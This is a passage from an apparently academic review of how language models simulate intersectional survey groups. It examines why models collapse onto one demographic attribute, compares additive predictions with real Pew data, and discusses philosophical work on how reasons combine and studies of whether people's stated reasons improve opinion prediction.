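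Leaving out the population term could have distorted these results, because the models' errors for the population are nearly as large as their errors for pairs. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos included the term, the single attribute's share for GPT-4o-mini fell to 73.6 percent. The two calibration points also fell, to 35.5 and 83.1 percent, so the index dropped only to 0.80.

"Collapse" includes the partial loss of an attribute. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos fitted weights to the models' errors, the two weights added up to about 1, and the larger one typically made up 88 percent of the total, so the weaker attribute often still had a small effect. But the models don't simply average their answers for the two groups. If they did, the weights would be equal, and the error would point in the same direction as the sum, making the sum the best match.

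Real people were scored on their differences from the population and models on their errors, so the two results may not be directly comparable. Rennard and Xypolopoulos therefore also scored GPT-4o-mini the way they scored people. The additive rule won 9.3 percent of the time, out of a possible 29.7 percent given the noise in the model's answers. That is 31 percent of what was attainable, compared with 90 percent for real people.

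A model that has memorised the public tables for single groups could produce a similar pattern, for example by repeating the table for Republicans when prompted as a Black Republican. If memorisation were the cause, collapse should be most common where the model's answers for component groups are most accurate, but it was equally common at all levels of accuracy.

### Which attribute survives

Religion and race distinguish real Americans' answers more than the other attributes do. The average distance from the population is 0.088 for groups defined by religion, 0.080 for race, 0.071 for party and 0.039 for gender. GPT-4o-mini exaggerates the distances for party (0.130) and gender (0.074), but its distances for race and religion are about right.

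A model that can use only one attribute would do best to use the one that matters more for the question. The models do this only slightly more often than chance. They used the attribute with the larger real difference in 53 to 58 percent of cases, compared with 50 to 52 percent when the labels were shuffled at random.

Race survived 9.5 percentage points less often than it was the stronger attribute in real answers, and religion 5 points less often, while gender survived 12.5 points more often. Race survived too rarely even in the survey wave about racial issues. The shortfall was mainly among minorities. In GPT-4o-mini, it was 19 points for Black respondents, 21 for atheists and 23 for Jewish respondents, whereas being White survived 16 points too often.

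When Rennard and Xypolopoulos compared the simulated groups with one another rather than with real answers, party outweighed race in 73 percent of comparisons. A simulated Black Republican therefore tends to resemble a simulated Republican more than a simulated Black person.

The bias in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B must come mostly from the text they learned from, or from how they learned from it, rather than from safety training, which teaches models to be careful about race and religion. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has only learned to continue text, already under-retained race by 10.8 points, and later training changed this by less than a point. Mistral-7B gave a similar result. The closed models can't be compared this way because their base versions are not public.

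### Different prompts

Asking for 1,000 people at once does not seem to explain why models simplify. Rennard and Xypolopoulos also had models answer as one person at a time, and read the probability of each answer directly from some of them. One attribute still dominated in 75 to 83 percent of cases. The order of the attributes in the prompt also made little difference.

Explicit instructions did not help either. Telling GPT-4o-mini to integrate both identities changed the single attribute's share from 79.4 to 79.5 percent, and telling it to reason step by step brought the share to 79.0 percent. With the same instructions, the share in Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 79.7 percent to 83.1 and 85.5 percent, respectively. These figures are uncalibrated, and the instructions may have changed the noise in the answers, so they are only weak evidence that reasoning makes collapse worse, but they give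 no sign that it helps.

In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues tested five open models on 15 intersectional groups and reported that the way a prompt describes a persona can significantly change the results. This is compatible with the previous finding, because a better prompt could make the answers more accurate without giving the second attribute more weight.

All the prompts that Rennard and Xypolopoulos tried list the attributes explicitly. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) warn against drawing conclusions from a single such cue. A life story or a long interview might work differently. Someone's account of growing up in a Black church and later joining the Republican Party contains information that a list lacks about how the two identities fit together.

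### Why better combining would not make the models accurate

If collapse were the main reason for the models' errors, one could correct the errors by asking the models for each component group's answers separately and adding them. Rennard and Xypolopoulos tried this, then repeated it with the component groups' real survey answers.

| Prediction for pairs | Average error |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini's own answers for the pair | 0.238 |
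| GPT-4o-mini's answers for the component groups, added | 0.247 |
| Real answers of the component groups, added | 0.062 |

Adding the model's own answers for each group was slightly worse than asking it about the pair directly. Adding the real answers cut the error to about a quarter. Both sums use the same rule, so the difference must come from the inputs, and the model's answers for Republicans and for Black Americans are already wrong before they are combined.

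An error of 0.062 is about what a perfect prediction would show, given the noise floor. This comparison slightly favors the additive rule, because Black Republicans are among the respondents who determine the figures for Republicans and for Black Americans, so some of the same chance errors appear in both the prediction and the answers it is tested against. To avoid this overlap, Rennard and Xypolopoulos computed the component groups' answers from one half of the respondents and tested the prediction on the other half. The error was 0.106. Two halves of the same pair differed by 0.134, which implies that a perfect prediction would have had an error of about 0.095, so the additive rule remained close to the limit.

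For component groups alone, GPT-4o-mini's average error was 0.212. The real component groups differ from the national population by less than 0.09 on average, whichever attribute defines them, so predicting the national result for every group would have been more accurate than using the model.

Some of the model's error may come from how it was tested. The prompts named no year, so the model may have attributed opinions from 2024 to people surveyed in 2018. It also assigned 5.1 percent of its simulated respondents to "refused", compared with 0.7 percent of real respondents. Excluding refusals lowers the error for component groups to 0.168, still well above 0.09.

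For this reason, collapse currently reduces accuracy only a little, but it could reduce it more as models improve. GPT-5.5's error was 34 to 38 percent lower than GPT-4o-mini's on the same questions, and it collapsed just as often. In the constructed example, 69 percent of group A says yes and the additive prediction for the pair is 58 percent. A future model that could predict both component groups perfectly but used only A would be off by 11 points.

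Once sampling noise was removed, errors were similar for unusual and common combinations of identities. For Republican atheists, sampling noise accounted for 0.099 of the raw error of 0.277. Earlier reports that models perform worst on unexpected combinations may therefore partly reflect small samples, although those reports examined open-ended text, a different task.

### What an average can hide

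The additive rule's good average result can hide exceptions, as a high PCV can in the health studies. The average covers about 336,000 combinations of pairs and questions. If 5 percent of them had an interaction of 20 points and the rest had none, the average error would rise by at most 0.01.

Their evidence is also limited to closed questions put to Americans in English. They tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on only two waves, one about local crime and personal worries and one about science, and they tested no flagship model released since. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), a later paper, runs survey personas on the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, but it measures how much simulated people differ from one another, not how their attributes combine.

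American opinions on climate change include an exception that an average can hide. In *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave six models the demographic profiles of 978 survey respondents and compared the models' answers to 20 questions with the respondents' own. Women were more concerned about the climate than men among White and Hispanic respondents, but slightly less concerned than men among Black respondents. The models predicted that women would be more concerned in all three groups.

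An additive prediction would probably have been wrong in the same way, because most respondents are White and the overall gender difference mainly reflects the difference between White men and White women.

The models overestimated Black women's concern relative to Black men's by only about 4 points, which would barely affect an average error. But a campaign deciding whether to address Black women or Black men would still get the wrong answer.

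Kim and colleagues report much larger errors for some combinations of three identities. The models underestimated the concern of very conservative Black men by 19 points and slightly overestimated that of very conservative Black women. But the number of comparisons in the analysis implies that the survey had only about 100 Black respondents, and few of them can have been very conservative. These figures need confirmation from a larger sample, whereas the basic gender reversal is based on all of the roughly 100 Black respondents.

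### Ratings of offensive text

In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) studied how people judge texts rather than what they think about public issues. They asked 23 open models to rate how offensive, intimate or polite a text is, first without a profile and then as a person with one or two attributes. They compared the predicted ratings with those of real people with those attributes, using a score from 0 to 1 based on the Wasserstein distance. They focused on how much the score changed when the prompt named the attributes.

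Instruction-tuned models, which have learned to follow requests, often predicted worse when the prompt named a minority. On offensiveness, the prediction score fell by 0.074 for Black people, 0.035 for women and 0.087 for Black women, the largest fall in the study. Black raters found the texts more offensive than others did by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the models' ratings rose by 0.080. For women, the models' ratings rose by 0.039, although women's real ratings were almost the same as the average.

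The fall for Black women is smaller than the sum of the two separate falls, 0.109. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the effects of the attributes are not additive. This fits with collapse but is weak evidence for it, because the scores measure distance from three different targets, the ratings of Black people, of women and of Black women. Even if a model added its two adjustments exactly, the changes in its scores would not have to add. Each text also had only about six ratings on average, so the target for Black women on a given text may be the opinion of one or two people.

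They also attribute the harm to instruction tuning, because naming a group improved base models' predictions for every group. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that base models, including Llama-3.1-8B, which both studies used, already gave race too little weight when the prompt also mentioned party. These findings are compatible because a base model can still get closer to Black Americans' views when the prompt mentions only race.

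### Information that does not reach the answer

When an attribute has no visible effect on a model's answer, the model may not have encoded it, or may have encoded it but made little use of it. Rennard and Xypolopoulos looked only at answers, so their results don't show which happened. Other researchers have examined the activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a prompt.

In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found that models infer demographic attributes from names and occupations and represent them as directions in activation space. If race and gender each have a direction, a model could represent a Black woman by combining the two directions.

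Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested something close to this in five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote conversations that hinted at a user's race, gender or age and ended with a request for five films. For each conversation, they measured how the model's activations differed from those in a neutral version. They tried to reconstruct the difference caused by two hints together from those caused by each hint alone, using the same kind of weights that Rennard and Xypolopoulos fitted to survey answers.

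In Llama-3-8B, the average weights for race and gender were 0.84 and 0.80, close to the human values and far from collapse. Across all models, two hints reconstructed the difference with an average fit of 0.65, compared with 0.44 for one hint (1 would be perfect). Adding a second hint can never worsen the fit, but an unrelated direction would improve it very little in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the size of the improvement is informative.

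The recommended films changed less than the activations might suggest. With both hints, the recommendations shifted 28 to 38 percent less than the sum of the shifts for the separate hints. Part of this shortfall may come from the measure, because any change to a conversation can alter the recommendations a little, and the sum counts this effect twice. Yan and colleagues warn that the internal and external measures are not directly comparable, so they cannot tell where the effect is lost. Recommending films to someone who drops hints is also a different task from predicting the opinions of a named group. Still, their result makes it plausible that a model can give a collapsed answer even when it represents both attributes internally.

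Something similar may explain why models are so inaccurate about component groups. In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, Jahanparast, Hong and Chang looked inside language models for knowledge of the opinions of 22 demographic groups. Estimates from the models' activations were 52 to 66 percent better aligned with people's real answers than the models' output was. The knowledge appeared in the middle layers and was lost at the unembedding, the last step, which converts activations into probabilities for the next word. They also found internal features that respond to particular groups, and changing these features made the models' answers more or less like the group's.

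Researchers usually read such knowledge with a probe, a small predictor trained on the activations, so some of the improvement could come from the survey data used to train the probe rather than from the model itself. But if the estimates are also accurate for groups and questions that the probe has not seen, they would address the larger of the two faults that Rennard and Xypolopoulos identified. Researchers could read the opinions of Republicans and of Black Americans from the activations separately and add them outside the model, where collapse cannot affect the result. The prediction would then be as good as those two estimates, except where the identities interact.

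## How the reasons of two groups can combine

The additive rule does well on average, but it misses exceptions such as the reversed gender gap in Black Americans' concern about the climate. Knowing people's reasons might help to predict these exceptions. Such predictions would require knowing which reasons the members of a subgroup hold and how two reasons together affect a person's opinion.

### Stated, motivating and attributed reasons

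Suppose a town is considering closing its high street to cars. A man tells a pollster that he is against it because the shops would lose customers. That is his stated reason, but the reason that moves him may be that he parks there every day. His neighbour attributes a third reason to him, that he just dislikes cyclists.

Predicting opinions depends on the reasons that move people, but nobody can observe these directly. Surveys can collect stated reasons, which may predict opinions even when they don't cause them. If most people who mention the shops also park on the high street, mentioning the shops predicts opposition. But this prediction may fail in a subgroup such as people without cars. They have no parking space to lose, so those who mention the shops may be much less opposed.

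The reasons an observer attributes to a group depend on the observer's theory of that group. *Stereotypes as Explanatory Frameworks* notes that stereotypes often include assumptions about causes, such as why members of a group are poor. A language model that explains why Republicans favour a policy is also an observer, unless it works from reasons Republicans themselves have given.

Philosophers also distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which actually count for or against the act (*Weighing Reasons*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Most philosophical work on combining reasons is about normative ones. It can show which ways of combining are possible, but not how common each is among survey respondents.

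### When two reasons meet in one person

The simplest possibility is that the reasons add. Cyclists may favour closing the high street because it would be safer, and people with asthma because the air would be cleaner. A cyclist with asthma has both reasons, so is more likely to be in favour than someone with only one.

In Nair's *How Do Reasons Accrue?*, it costs a traveller $25 to cross a bridge to reach a film worth $20 to them and a restaurant worth $15. Neither alone is worth the toll, but the two together are. If everyone valued the film and the restaurant at these amounts, nobody with only one of the two reasons would cross and everybody with both would. Reasons that add within a person can therefore produce a large interaction between groups in the share who say yes, because a yes-or-no opinion changes only when the total passes a threshold.

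One reason can also outweigh the other. A shopkeeper with asthma would like the cleaner air from the closure, but he opposes it because he expects to lose customers, and they matter more to him. He still values cleaner air, so he might support the closure if he expected to lose fewer customers.

In other cases, one reason removes the other's force. Drivers may oppose the closure because they would lose their usual route, but a disabled driver no longer has that reason if the town exempts disabled drivers. Philosophers call such a fact a disabler. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a promise may give no reason to keep it because it was coerced. A reason can also lose only part of its force, or keep its force while the person sets it aside. A councillor who owns a shop on the high street may disregard her profits when she votes, even though they matter to her.

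A single survey question can't show whether one reason outweighs or disables another, because in both cases a person with both reasons answers like a person with only one of them. Changing the strength of the losing reason can show which is happening. If the closure would improve the air much more than expected, some shopkeepers with asthma should start to support it. Making the detour longer should not change exempt drivers' opinions.

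Finally, a combination can create a reason that neither group has. Parents may favour the closure because it makes the street safer for children, and night-shift workers may not care because they drive when the street is empty. But a parent who works nights may oppose it because she drives straight from work to take her children to school. This case is the hardest to predict from the component groups, since her reason is rare among both parents and night-shift workers. A model would need some information about such a parent's daily routine to predict it.

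### From reasons to yes-shares

Call the set of reasons that a person holds their reason profile. With two possible reasons there are four profiles: only the first, only the second, both, or neither. The subgroup's yes-share is then

yes-share = Σ (share of the subgroup with the profile × yes-share among those members),

where the sum runs over all profiles. This is just a weighted average, so it is always true. It becomes a prediction only with two assumptions, because nobody has observed either quantity in an unseen subgroup. One assumption is that a reason works alike across groups, so that people with the same profile are equally likely to say yes whichever groups they belong to. The other is that the subgroup's mix of reasons can be inferred from the component groups.

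The yes rates in the constructed groups from earlier, 69 percent in A and 39 percent in B, could arise from two reasons. Reason 1 favours a yes, and 60 percent of A and 20 percent of B hold it. Reason 2 favours a no, and 10 percent of A and 50 percent of B hold it. People who belong to both A and B hold reason 1 at A's rate, 60 percent, and reason 2 at B's rate, 50 percent. In every group the two reasons are statistically independent. Reason 2 defeats reason 1, so people with both answer like people with only reason 2.

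| Profile | Yes-share | Share of A | Share of B | Share of the intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason 1 only | 90% | 54% | 10% | 30% |
| Reason 2 only | 20% | 4% | 40% | 20% |
| Both | 20% | 6% | 10% | 30% |
| Neither | 50% | 36% | 40% | 20% |
| **Whole group says yes** | | **69%** | **39%** | **47%** |

For the intersection, the four profiles contribute 27, 4, 6 and 10 points, which add up to 47 percent. The additive rule predicts 58 percent, which is 11 points too high, largely because people who hold both reasons are rare in A and in B but make up 30 percent of the intersection.

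The result changes a lot if the reasons combine differently. The next table also requires a figure for the population. If a quarter of the population holds each reason, again independently, the formula gives the 50 percent used earlier.

| Yes-share among people with both reasons | A | B | Population | Intersection | Additive rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (reason 2 wins) | 68.6% | 39.0% | 50.0% | 47.0% | 57.6% |
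| 60% (effects add) | 71.0% | 43.0% | 52.5% | 59.0% | 61.5% |
| 90% (reason 1 wins) | 72.8% | 46.0% | 54.4% | 68.0% | 64.4% |

If reason 1 outweighs reason 2 instead of the reverse, the total rises by only 4 points in A and 7 in B, but by 21 in their intersection. As in the voucher example, the totals for A and B barely reflect the difference.

Data that record each person's reasons along with their answer are more informative. Among 1,000 members of A, 60 hold both reasons. If the intersection makes up 3 percent of A, only about 9 of the 60 belong to it. The other 51 are enough to tell whether the share of yes answers among people with both reasons is closer to 20 or 90 percent, without any answers from the intersection. Probably the best argument for using reasons is that some people outside the subgroup hold the same two reasons.

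The argument assumes that a reason affects people's answers the same way in every group. Two people may both say they want "less government" and mean quite different things. If people in the intersection who have only reason 1 said yes 70 percent of the time instead of 90, then 41 percent of the intersection would say yes, not 47.

Inferring the mix of reasons is just as risky. Applying the additive rule to the reasons themselves gives 60 + 20 − 25 = 55 percent for reason 1, close to the true 60, but 10 + 50 − 25 = 35 percent for reason 2, instead of 50. If reason 2 decides the answer of people who hold both, the predicted yes-share is then 54 percent. Even the true figures of 60 and 50 percent would not determine the yes-share, because anywhere from 10 to 50 percent of the intersection could hold both reasons. As that overlap grows, the yes-share falls from 55 to 39 percent.

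By the same arithmetic, the additive rule is exact when both the effects of the reasons on the yes-share and the shares of people who hold each reason add. The effects add in the middle row of the table, where reason 1 raises the yes-share by 40 points and reason 2 lowers it by 30. The remaining error of 2.5 points arises only because the two reasons are more common in the intersection than the additive rule implies.

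These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. When reason 1 overrides the other, the additive rule is off by less than 4 points even though the effects don't add. So the near-additivity of real subgroups in Pew's surveys doesn't show that people's reasons add. Perhaps few people hold reasons that conflict, or the departures from additivity cancel out.

With ten possible reasons instead of two, there are 1,024 profiles, most of which will have few or no respondents. This shortage of data makes combinations of reasons hard to measure, just as it did for combinations of groups. A researcher would have to assume a simple rule for how reasons combine, and the obvious choice is again addition.

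### Kagan's objection to adding

Moral philosophers often test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown, 2020) describes a famous example by James Rachels. In one case, a man drowns his cousin. In the other, he plans to drown him but finds him already drowning and lets him die. The two acts seem equally bad, so Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die can't by itself make active euthanasia worse than passive euthanasia.

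Kagan (1988) attacked this form of argument in *The additive fallacy*. The argument works only if the moral status of an act is the sum of separate contributions from each factor, so that a factor contributes the same amount in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports several of his objections. One is that killing could seem far worse than letting die in another pair of cases, and the same reasoning would then show that killing is both worse and not worse. Kagan also asks why the factors should add rather than, say, multiply. If they multiplied, a factor could make a large difference in one pair of cases and none in another, where a second factor was zero.

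The same mistake is possible in the worked example. Among people without reason 2, reason 1 raises the share who say yes from 50 to 90 percent. Among people with reason 2, that share is 20 percent with or without reason 1. A researcher who looked only at people with reason 2 would conclude that reason 1 doesn't matter, which is false for most of group A.

In *The Structure of Normative Ethics*, Kagan (1992) holds that the rightness of an act depends on how several factors interact, and that one can outweigh another. For instance, if the only way to save a drowning person is to steal a boat, whether stealing it is right depends on whether the life outweighs the owner's rights. This leaves open what kind of function combines the factors.

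### Restricting addition to independent reasons

One reply keeps addition but limits the reasons it applies to. Nair starts from cases in which simple addition fails. Heat and rain are each a reason not to go running, but together they may be a weaker reason, because heat is less unpleasant in the rain. Addition also fails in the bridge example if the film and the restaurant's only sitting are at the same time, because the two reasons to cross are then no stronger together than one alone.

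Nair's clearest case is about beliefs. John and Bill avoid each other, and someone wonders whether exactly one of them will come to a party. If there is a 20 percent chance that only John comes, a 20 percent chance that only Bill comes, and a 1 percent chance that both come, then the chance that exactly one comes is 40 percent. Learning that John is coming raises it to 95 percent (20/21), and learning instead that Bill is coming does the same. Learning that both are coming lowers it to zero. Similarly, two component groups can each lean strongly towards yes while everybody in their intersection says no.

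Nair proposes that two reasons add when neither derives from a further reason. He calls such reasons independent, which is different from the statistical independence in the worked example. Heat is a reason not to run only because running in it is unpleasant, so the reason to count is how unpleasant the whole run would be, which already takes account of the rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar principle by Chris Tucker, which also excludes overlapping reasons. For example, the facts that an act would cause pain and that it would cause severe pain are both reasons against it, but adding them would count some of the pain twice.

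Brown makes a related point about value, arguing that Kagan's objection refutes only a naive kind of additivity, which counts the shared part of two overlapping things twice. For example, naive additivity rules out the Kantian view that happiness makes things better when the happy person is virtuous and worse when the person is vicious. A version that counts each part once allows this view, but it places almost no limits on how good any complete situation can be. A defender of addition can therefore avoid most counterexamples, but only with a principle that predicts very little.

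Nair acknowledges a similar difficulty for his own reply. People disagree about which reasons are derivative, and the film and the restaurant are derivative reasons to cross the bridge, so the restricted principle doesn't cover the case that made addition attractive. Nair is optimistic about repairing the principle, but the dispute has continued. *A dilemma for reasons additivity (2023)* argues that the additive model can handle cases in which one of two factors is enough or cases that require both factors, but not both kinds of case together.

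Applied to opinions, Kagan's argument shows that a reason's effect in one group need not carry over to people who also hold other reasons. Survey data are needed to find out how often the effect changes. The replies to it apply less easily to opinions because they concern how people should count reasons. A voter who opposes a tax because it is "unfair" and because it "hurts people like me" may be giving one complaint in two forms. A moral theory should not count that complaint twice, but the voter may well do so. If she does, a model that predicts her opinion should also count it twice.

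### How people imagine a combination

Kunda, Miller and Claire (1990) studied how people combine social categories with conflicting implications, such as being Harvard-educated and being a carpenter. When participants in their four studies described members of such combinations, they gave causal explanations and mentioned emergent attributes, which people did not use for either category alone. Someone might suppose, for instance, that a Harvard graduate who works as a carpenter gave up a high salary for work he loves, and so describe him as unmaterialistic.

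Participants also rated how likely members of each combination were to have various attributes. Their ratings of the separate categories did not fully predict their ratings of the combination. Participants used causal reasoning most often for combinations they found surprising, and surprise may have triggered it. Other psychologists have suggested that people simply average two categories that fit together, such as "female" and "nurse", and reason further only when the categories clash. Groom and colleagues note that people may see a Harvard-educated carpenter as quite unlike both Harvard graduates and carpenters, although he belongs to both groups.

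This resembles reason modelling, since people work out what someone is like by asking how the combination came about. But observers supply these reasons, and the studies measured what participants imagined about Harvard-educated carpenters, not what such carpenters think. An emergent attribute may be a real insight or just a plausible story. Black Republicans are also an unusual combination, so people probably tell such stories about them, and writing about them may contain more interaction between race and party than Black Republicans' own survey answers do. A language model that learned from this writing could give fluent reasons why Black Republicans differ from both component groups and still predict their answers less accurately than the additive rule does.

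### How people hold several identities together

Members of a subgroup also have their own view of how their groups fit together. *Social Identity Complexity* (Roccas and Brewer, 2002) is about how much overlap a person perceives between the groups they belong to. Someone who perceives a lot of overlap has a simple identity structure in which the groups merge into a single "us", while someone who accepts that the groups overlap only partly has a more complex and inclusive one. In the initial studies, this complexity was related to people's value priorities and tolerance of outsiders, and stress affected it.

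The perceived overlap between two groups can differ from the real overlap. Few Republicans are Black, but a Black Republican whose friends are mostly Black Republicans may feel that the two groups are nearly the same. Another, who spends Sundays at a mostly Black church and weekday evenings at mostly White party meetings, may be well aware that many people in each group would not feel at home in the other.

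Roccas and Brewer's results concern values and tolerance in general, so they don't show that such people give different answers about taxes or policing. They do suggest that two people with the same attributes, and even the same reasons, may combine them differently. In the worked example, the yes-share of 60 percent among people with both reasons seemed to come from adding the effects of the two reasons. It could equally come from a divided group, in which reason 1 outweighs reason 2 for 57 percent of people and reason 2 outweighs reason 1 for the other 43 percent (0.57 × 90 + 0.43 × 20 ≈ 60). An argument that weakened reason 2 might persuade many people if the effects add, but only the 43 percent if the group is divided.

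## Whether people's reasons improve a model's predictions

Predicting a subgroup's opinion from reasons can only work if reasons contain information that attributes and other answers lack. In *PRIMEX*, Koncel-Kedziorski, Joshi and Paek (2025) tested this on individuals. They asked 858 US residents 30 questions from three Pew waves: ten on medicine and food, ten on economic inequality, and ten on what the country will be like in 2050. For nine of these questions, three from each wave, respondents also explained their opinions in their own words. For example, one favoured animal research because most vaccines and cancer drugs had come out of animal trials. Respondents then filled in an 18-item questionnaire about their worldview, such as whether they see the world as safe or dangerous.

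The researchers then described each of 428 respondents to two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral-7B, and had the models choose that person's answers to other questions. In the mixed-topic test, the models received the nine explained opinions and predicted the other 21. In the cross-topic test, they received the ten opinions on medicine and food, three of them with explanations, and predicted the 20 on inequality and the future. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

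| What the model saw | GPT-4o, mixed topics | Mistral-7B, mixed topics | GPT-4o, across topics | Mistral-7B, across topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes only | 42.36 | 42.40 | 39.24 | 39.72 |
| Attributes and opinions | 45.15 | 44.37 | 39.82 | 40.12 |
| The same, plus worldview | 46.21 | 41.92 | 40.42 | 41.03 |
| The same, plus people's explanations | 48.12 | 46.20 | 40.21 | 40.40 |
| The same, plus model-written explanations | 46.30 | 45.13 | 40.02 | 40.37 |
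| Opinions, worldview and people's explanations | 48.31 | 45.44 | 40.68 | 40.78 |

On mixed topics, adding people's explanations for nine of their opinions raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 45.15 to 48.12 percent, or about 0.6 more correct answers per person out of 21. This gain is small, but it is about as large as the 2.8-point gain from adding the nine opinions themselves to people's attributes.

### From one topic to another

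Across topics, the explanations raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 39.82 to 40.21 percent, which was not statistically significant. The change of topic may not be the only cause of this small gain, because the model also had three explanations instead of nine. If each explanation added the same amount, three would have added about one point, but they added 0.4.

The opinions allow a cleaner comparison because their number hardly changed. Nine opinions added 2.8 points on mixed topics, while ten opinions on medicine and food added 0.6 points to predictions about inequality and the future. Most of the loss therefore probably comes from the change of topic, which reduces the gain from opinions as well as from reasons.

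This is a problem for reason modelling, which assumes that a reason applies beyond the question that prompted it. If someone opposes one policy because they distrust the government, knowing this should help predict their views on other policies. Worldview, the most general kind of consideration in the data, did transfer a little. It raised Mistral-7B's cross-topic accuracy by a significant but small 0.9 points, or one more correct answer for every five or six people. GPT-4o improved significantly only when it had both worldview and explanations.

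A general inability to connect distant topics does not seem to explain the weak transfer. Ma and Powell (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, asked 376 US adults how far they agreed with 64 statements on a wide range of issues. They gave GPT-4o one answer at a time, with no reasons, and had it predict the answer to another statement. The correlations between statements in its predictions closely tracked those in the real answers (r = 0.77), and did so almost as closely for pairs of statements with little similarity in meaning (r = 0.72). For instance, real respondents who wanted the government to prioritise climate change also tended to think that more guns are bad for society (r = 0.58).

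The model evidently captured which attitudes go together, but it exaggerated these connections. Its implied correlations clustered near −1 and 1, while the real ones ran from −0.65 to 0.76. Views on organic food and animal research may be poor predictors of a person's views on inequality, whether or not the person explains them. A cross-topic test that started from economic opinions might have had better results.

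### What made an explanation useful

Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues also measured how useful each explanation was. They gave Mistral-7B a person's attributes and one opinion, with and without the explanation, and compared the probabilities that it assigned to the person's real answers to the test questions:

usefulness = average of [log P(real answer, with explanation) − log P(real answer, without it)]

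The mean was 0.024, which would raise a probability of 40 percent to about 41 percent. The best explanation, at 0.317, would raise the same probability to about 55 percent, and the worst, at −0.503, would lower it to about 24 percent.

The most useful explanations were on average more than twice as long as the least useful ones. Their wording was also closer to that of the test questions and answers, with a cosine similarity of 0.182 compared with 0.151. Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues suggest that longer explanations may contain more information that overlaps with the test questions. The least useful explanations contained more signs of the writer's worldview. GPT-4o judged that 53 percent of them indicated whether the writer sees the world as interesting or dull, compared with 36 percent of the most useful ones.

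An explanation may help by revealing the respondent's answers to other questions. One respondent, asked whether churches should help to reduce economic inequality, wrote that "we should use our framework of government to reduce economic inequality". A later question asked how much making government benefits more generous would do to reduce inequality. The explanation nearly answers that question, so the model only has to match the two. This may be why, of the nine questions, the one about churches produced the most useful explanations.

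The model-written explanations help separate these effects. The researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o to write an explanation from a person's attributes and a single answer. These explanations contain nothing about the person that the predicting model did not already have, so they can't give anything away. They still raised GPT-4o's accuracy on mixed topics by 1.15 points, almost two fifths of the gain from real explanations. This part of the gain presumably comes from general knowledge of which reasons go with which opinions. The other 1.8 points depend on what respondents wrote, and the data don't show how much of that came from reasons and how much from giveaways.

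Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues cite other work in which model-written reasons improved opinion prediction. *Aligning large language models with human opinions through persona selection and value–belief–norm reasoning* (Do and colleagues, 2025) has the model reason in terms of a person's values, beliefs and norms. *Improving language model personas via rationalization with psychological scaffolds* (Joshi and colleagues, 2025) has it write rationales using frameworks from psychology. The model supplies the reasons in both papers, so any gain shows that reasoning about people is useful but doesn't show that people's own reasons are.

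### Reasoning about who is judging

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, compared reasoning about people's attributes with merely stating them. They used three datasets in which people of different backgrounds judged whether texts were offensive. They treat each judgement as a sum:

judgement = crowd baseline + demographic shift + personal remainder

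The crowd baseline is the share of a broad public that would find the text offensive. The demographic shift is how far people with the annotator's attributes differ from that baseline, and the remainder is whatever the attributes can't explain. In one of the paper's examples, most people did not find a post offensive, but a Japanese annotator did. The model estimated a low baseline, added an upward shift because the topic is historically sensitive for Japanese readers, and correctly predicted the annotator's judgement.

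Each model estimated the baseline from 0 to 1 and then predicted whether the annotator would call the text offensive. In one version of the task, the model received only the text. A second version added the annotator's attributes and had the model give the direction of the shift: up, down or none. A third also had the model write a few sentences on how people with these attributes might read the text. The researchers prompted nine models and trained four smaller ones.

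| | Text only | Attributes stated | Attributes reasoned about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, accuracy (prompted) | 0.587 | 0.589 | 0.588 |
| Individuals, accuracy (trained) | 0.583 | 0.580 | 0.565 |
| Groups, squared error (prompted) | 0.263 | 0.230 | 0.235 |
| Groups, squared error (trained) | 0.198 | 0.179 | 0.181 |
| Population, squared error (prompted) | 0.191 | 0.132 | 0.128 |
| Population, squared error (trained) | 0.120 | 0.095 | 0.075 |

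The accuracy here is balanced between offensive and inoffensive judgements, so guessing would score 0.5. Attributes hardly improved it, but they did reduce the error for groups and for the population. Wang and colleagues explain the difference with a formula close to the one for the noise floor. When a model predicts the average judgement of n people, the expected squared error is

model's own error + σ²/n,

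where σ² is the variance of the personal remainder. Suppose that σ² is 0.21 and that attributes reduce the model's own error from 0.03 to 0.02. For one person, the total falls from 0.24 to 0.23, which is easy to miss. For the average of 30 people, it falls from 0.037 to 0.027, or by more than a quarter.

Some of the improvement may come simply from variation in the models' answers. The trained models always produced their most probable output, so a model that sees only the text should give the same yes-or-no answer for every annotator. Its estimate of the share who are offended is then 0 or 100 percent. Adding attributes makes the answers vary, which moves the estimate away from these extremes and tends to reduce the squared error even if the model changes its answers for the wrong groups. When Wang and colleagues rounded each group's average to a yes or a no and scored only the rounded answers,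 the trained models' F1 score (which combines the share of offensive judgements a model finds with the share of its offensive predictions that are correct) was 0.375 in all three versions.

The group estimates were also poor in absolute terms. Always answering 50 percent would give a squared error of at most 0.25, and the prompted models' errors were between 0.230 and 0.263. The models did much better when asked directly for a share. With attributes, their estimates of the crowd baseline had a squared error of about 0.05, although that baseline covers the whole crowd rather than a particular group.

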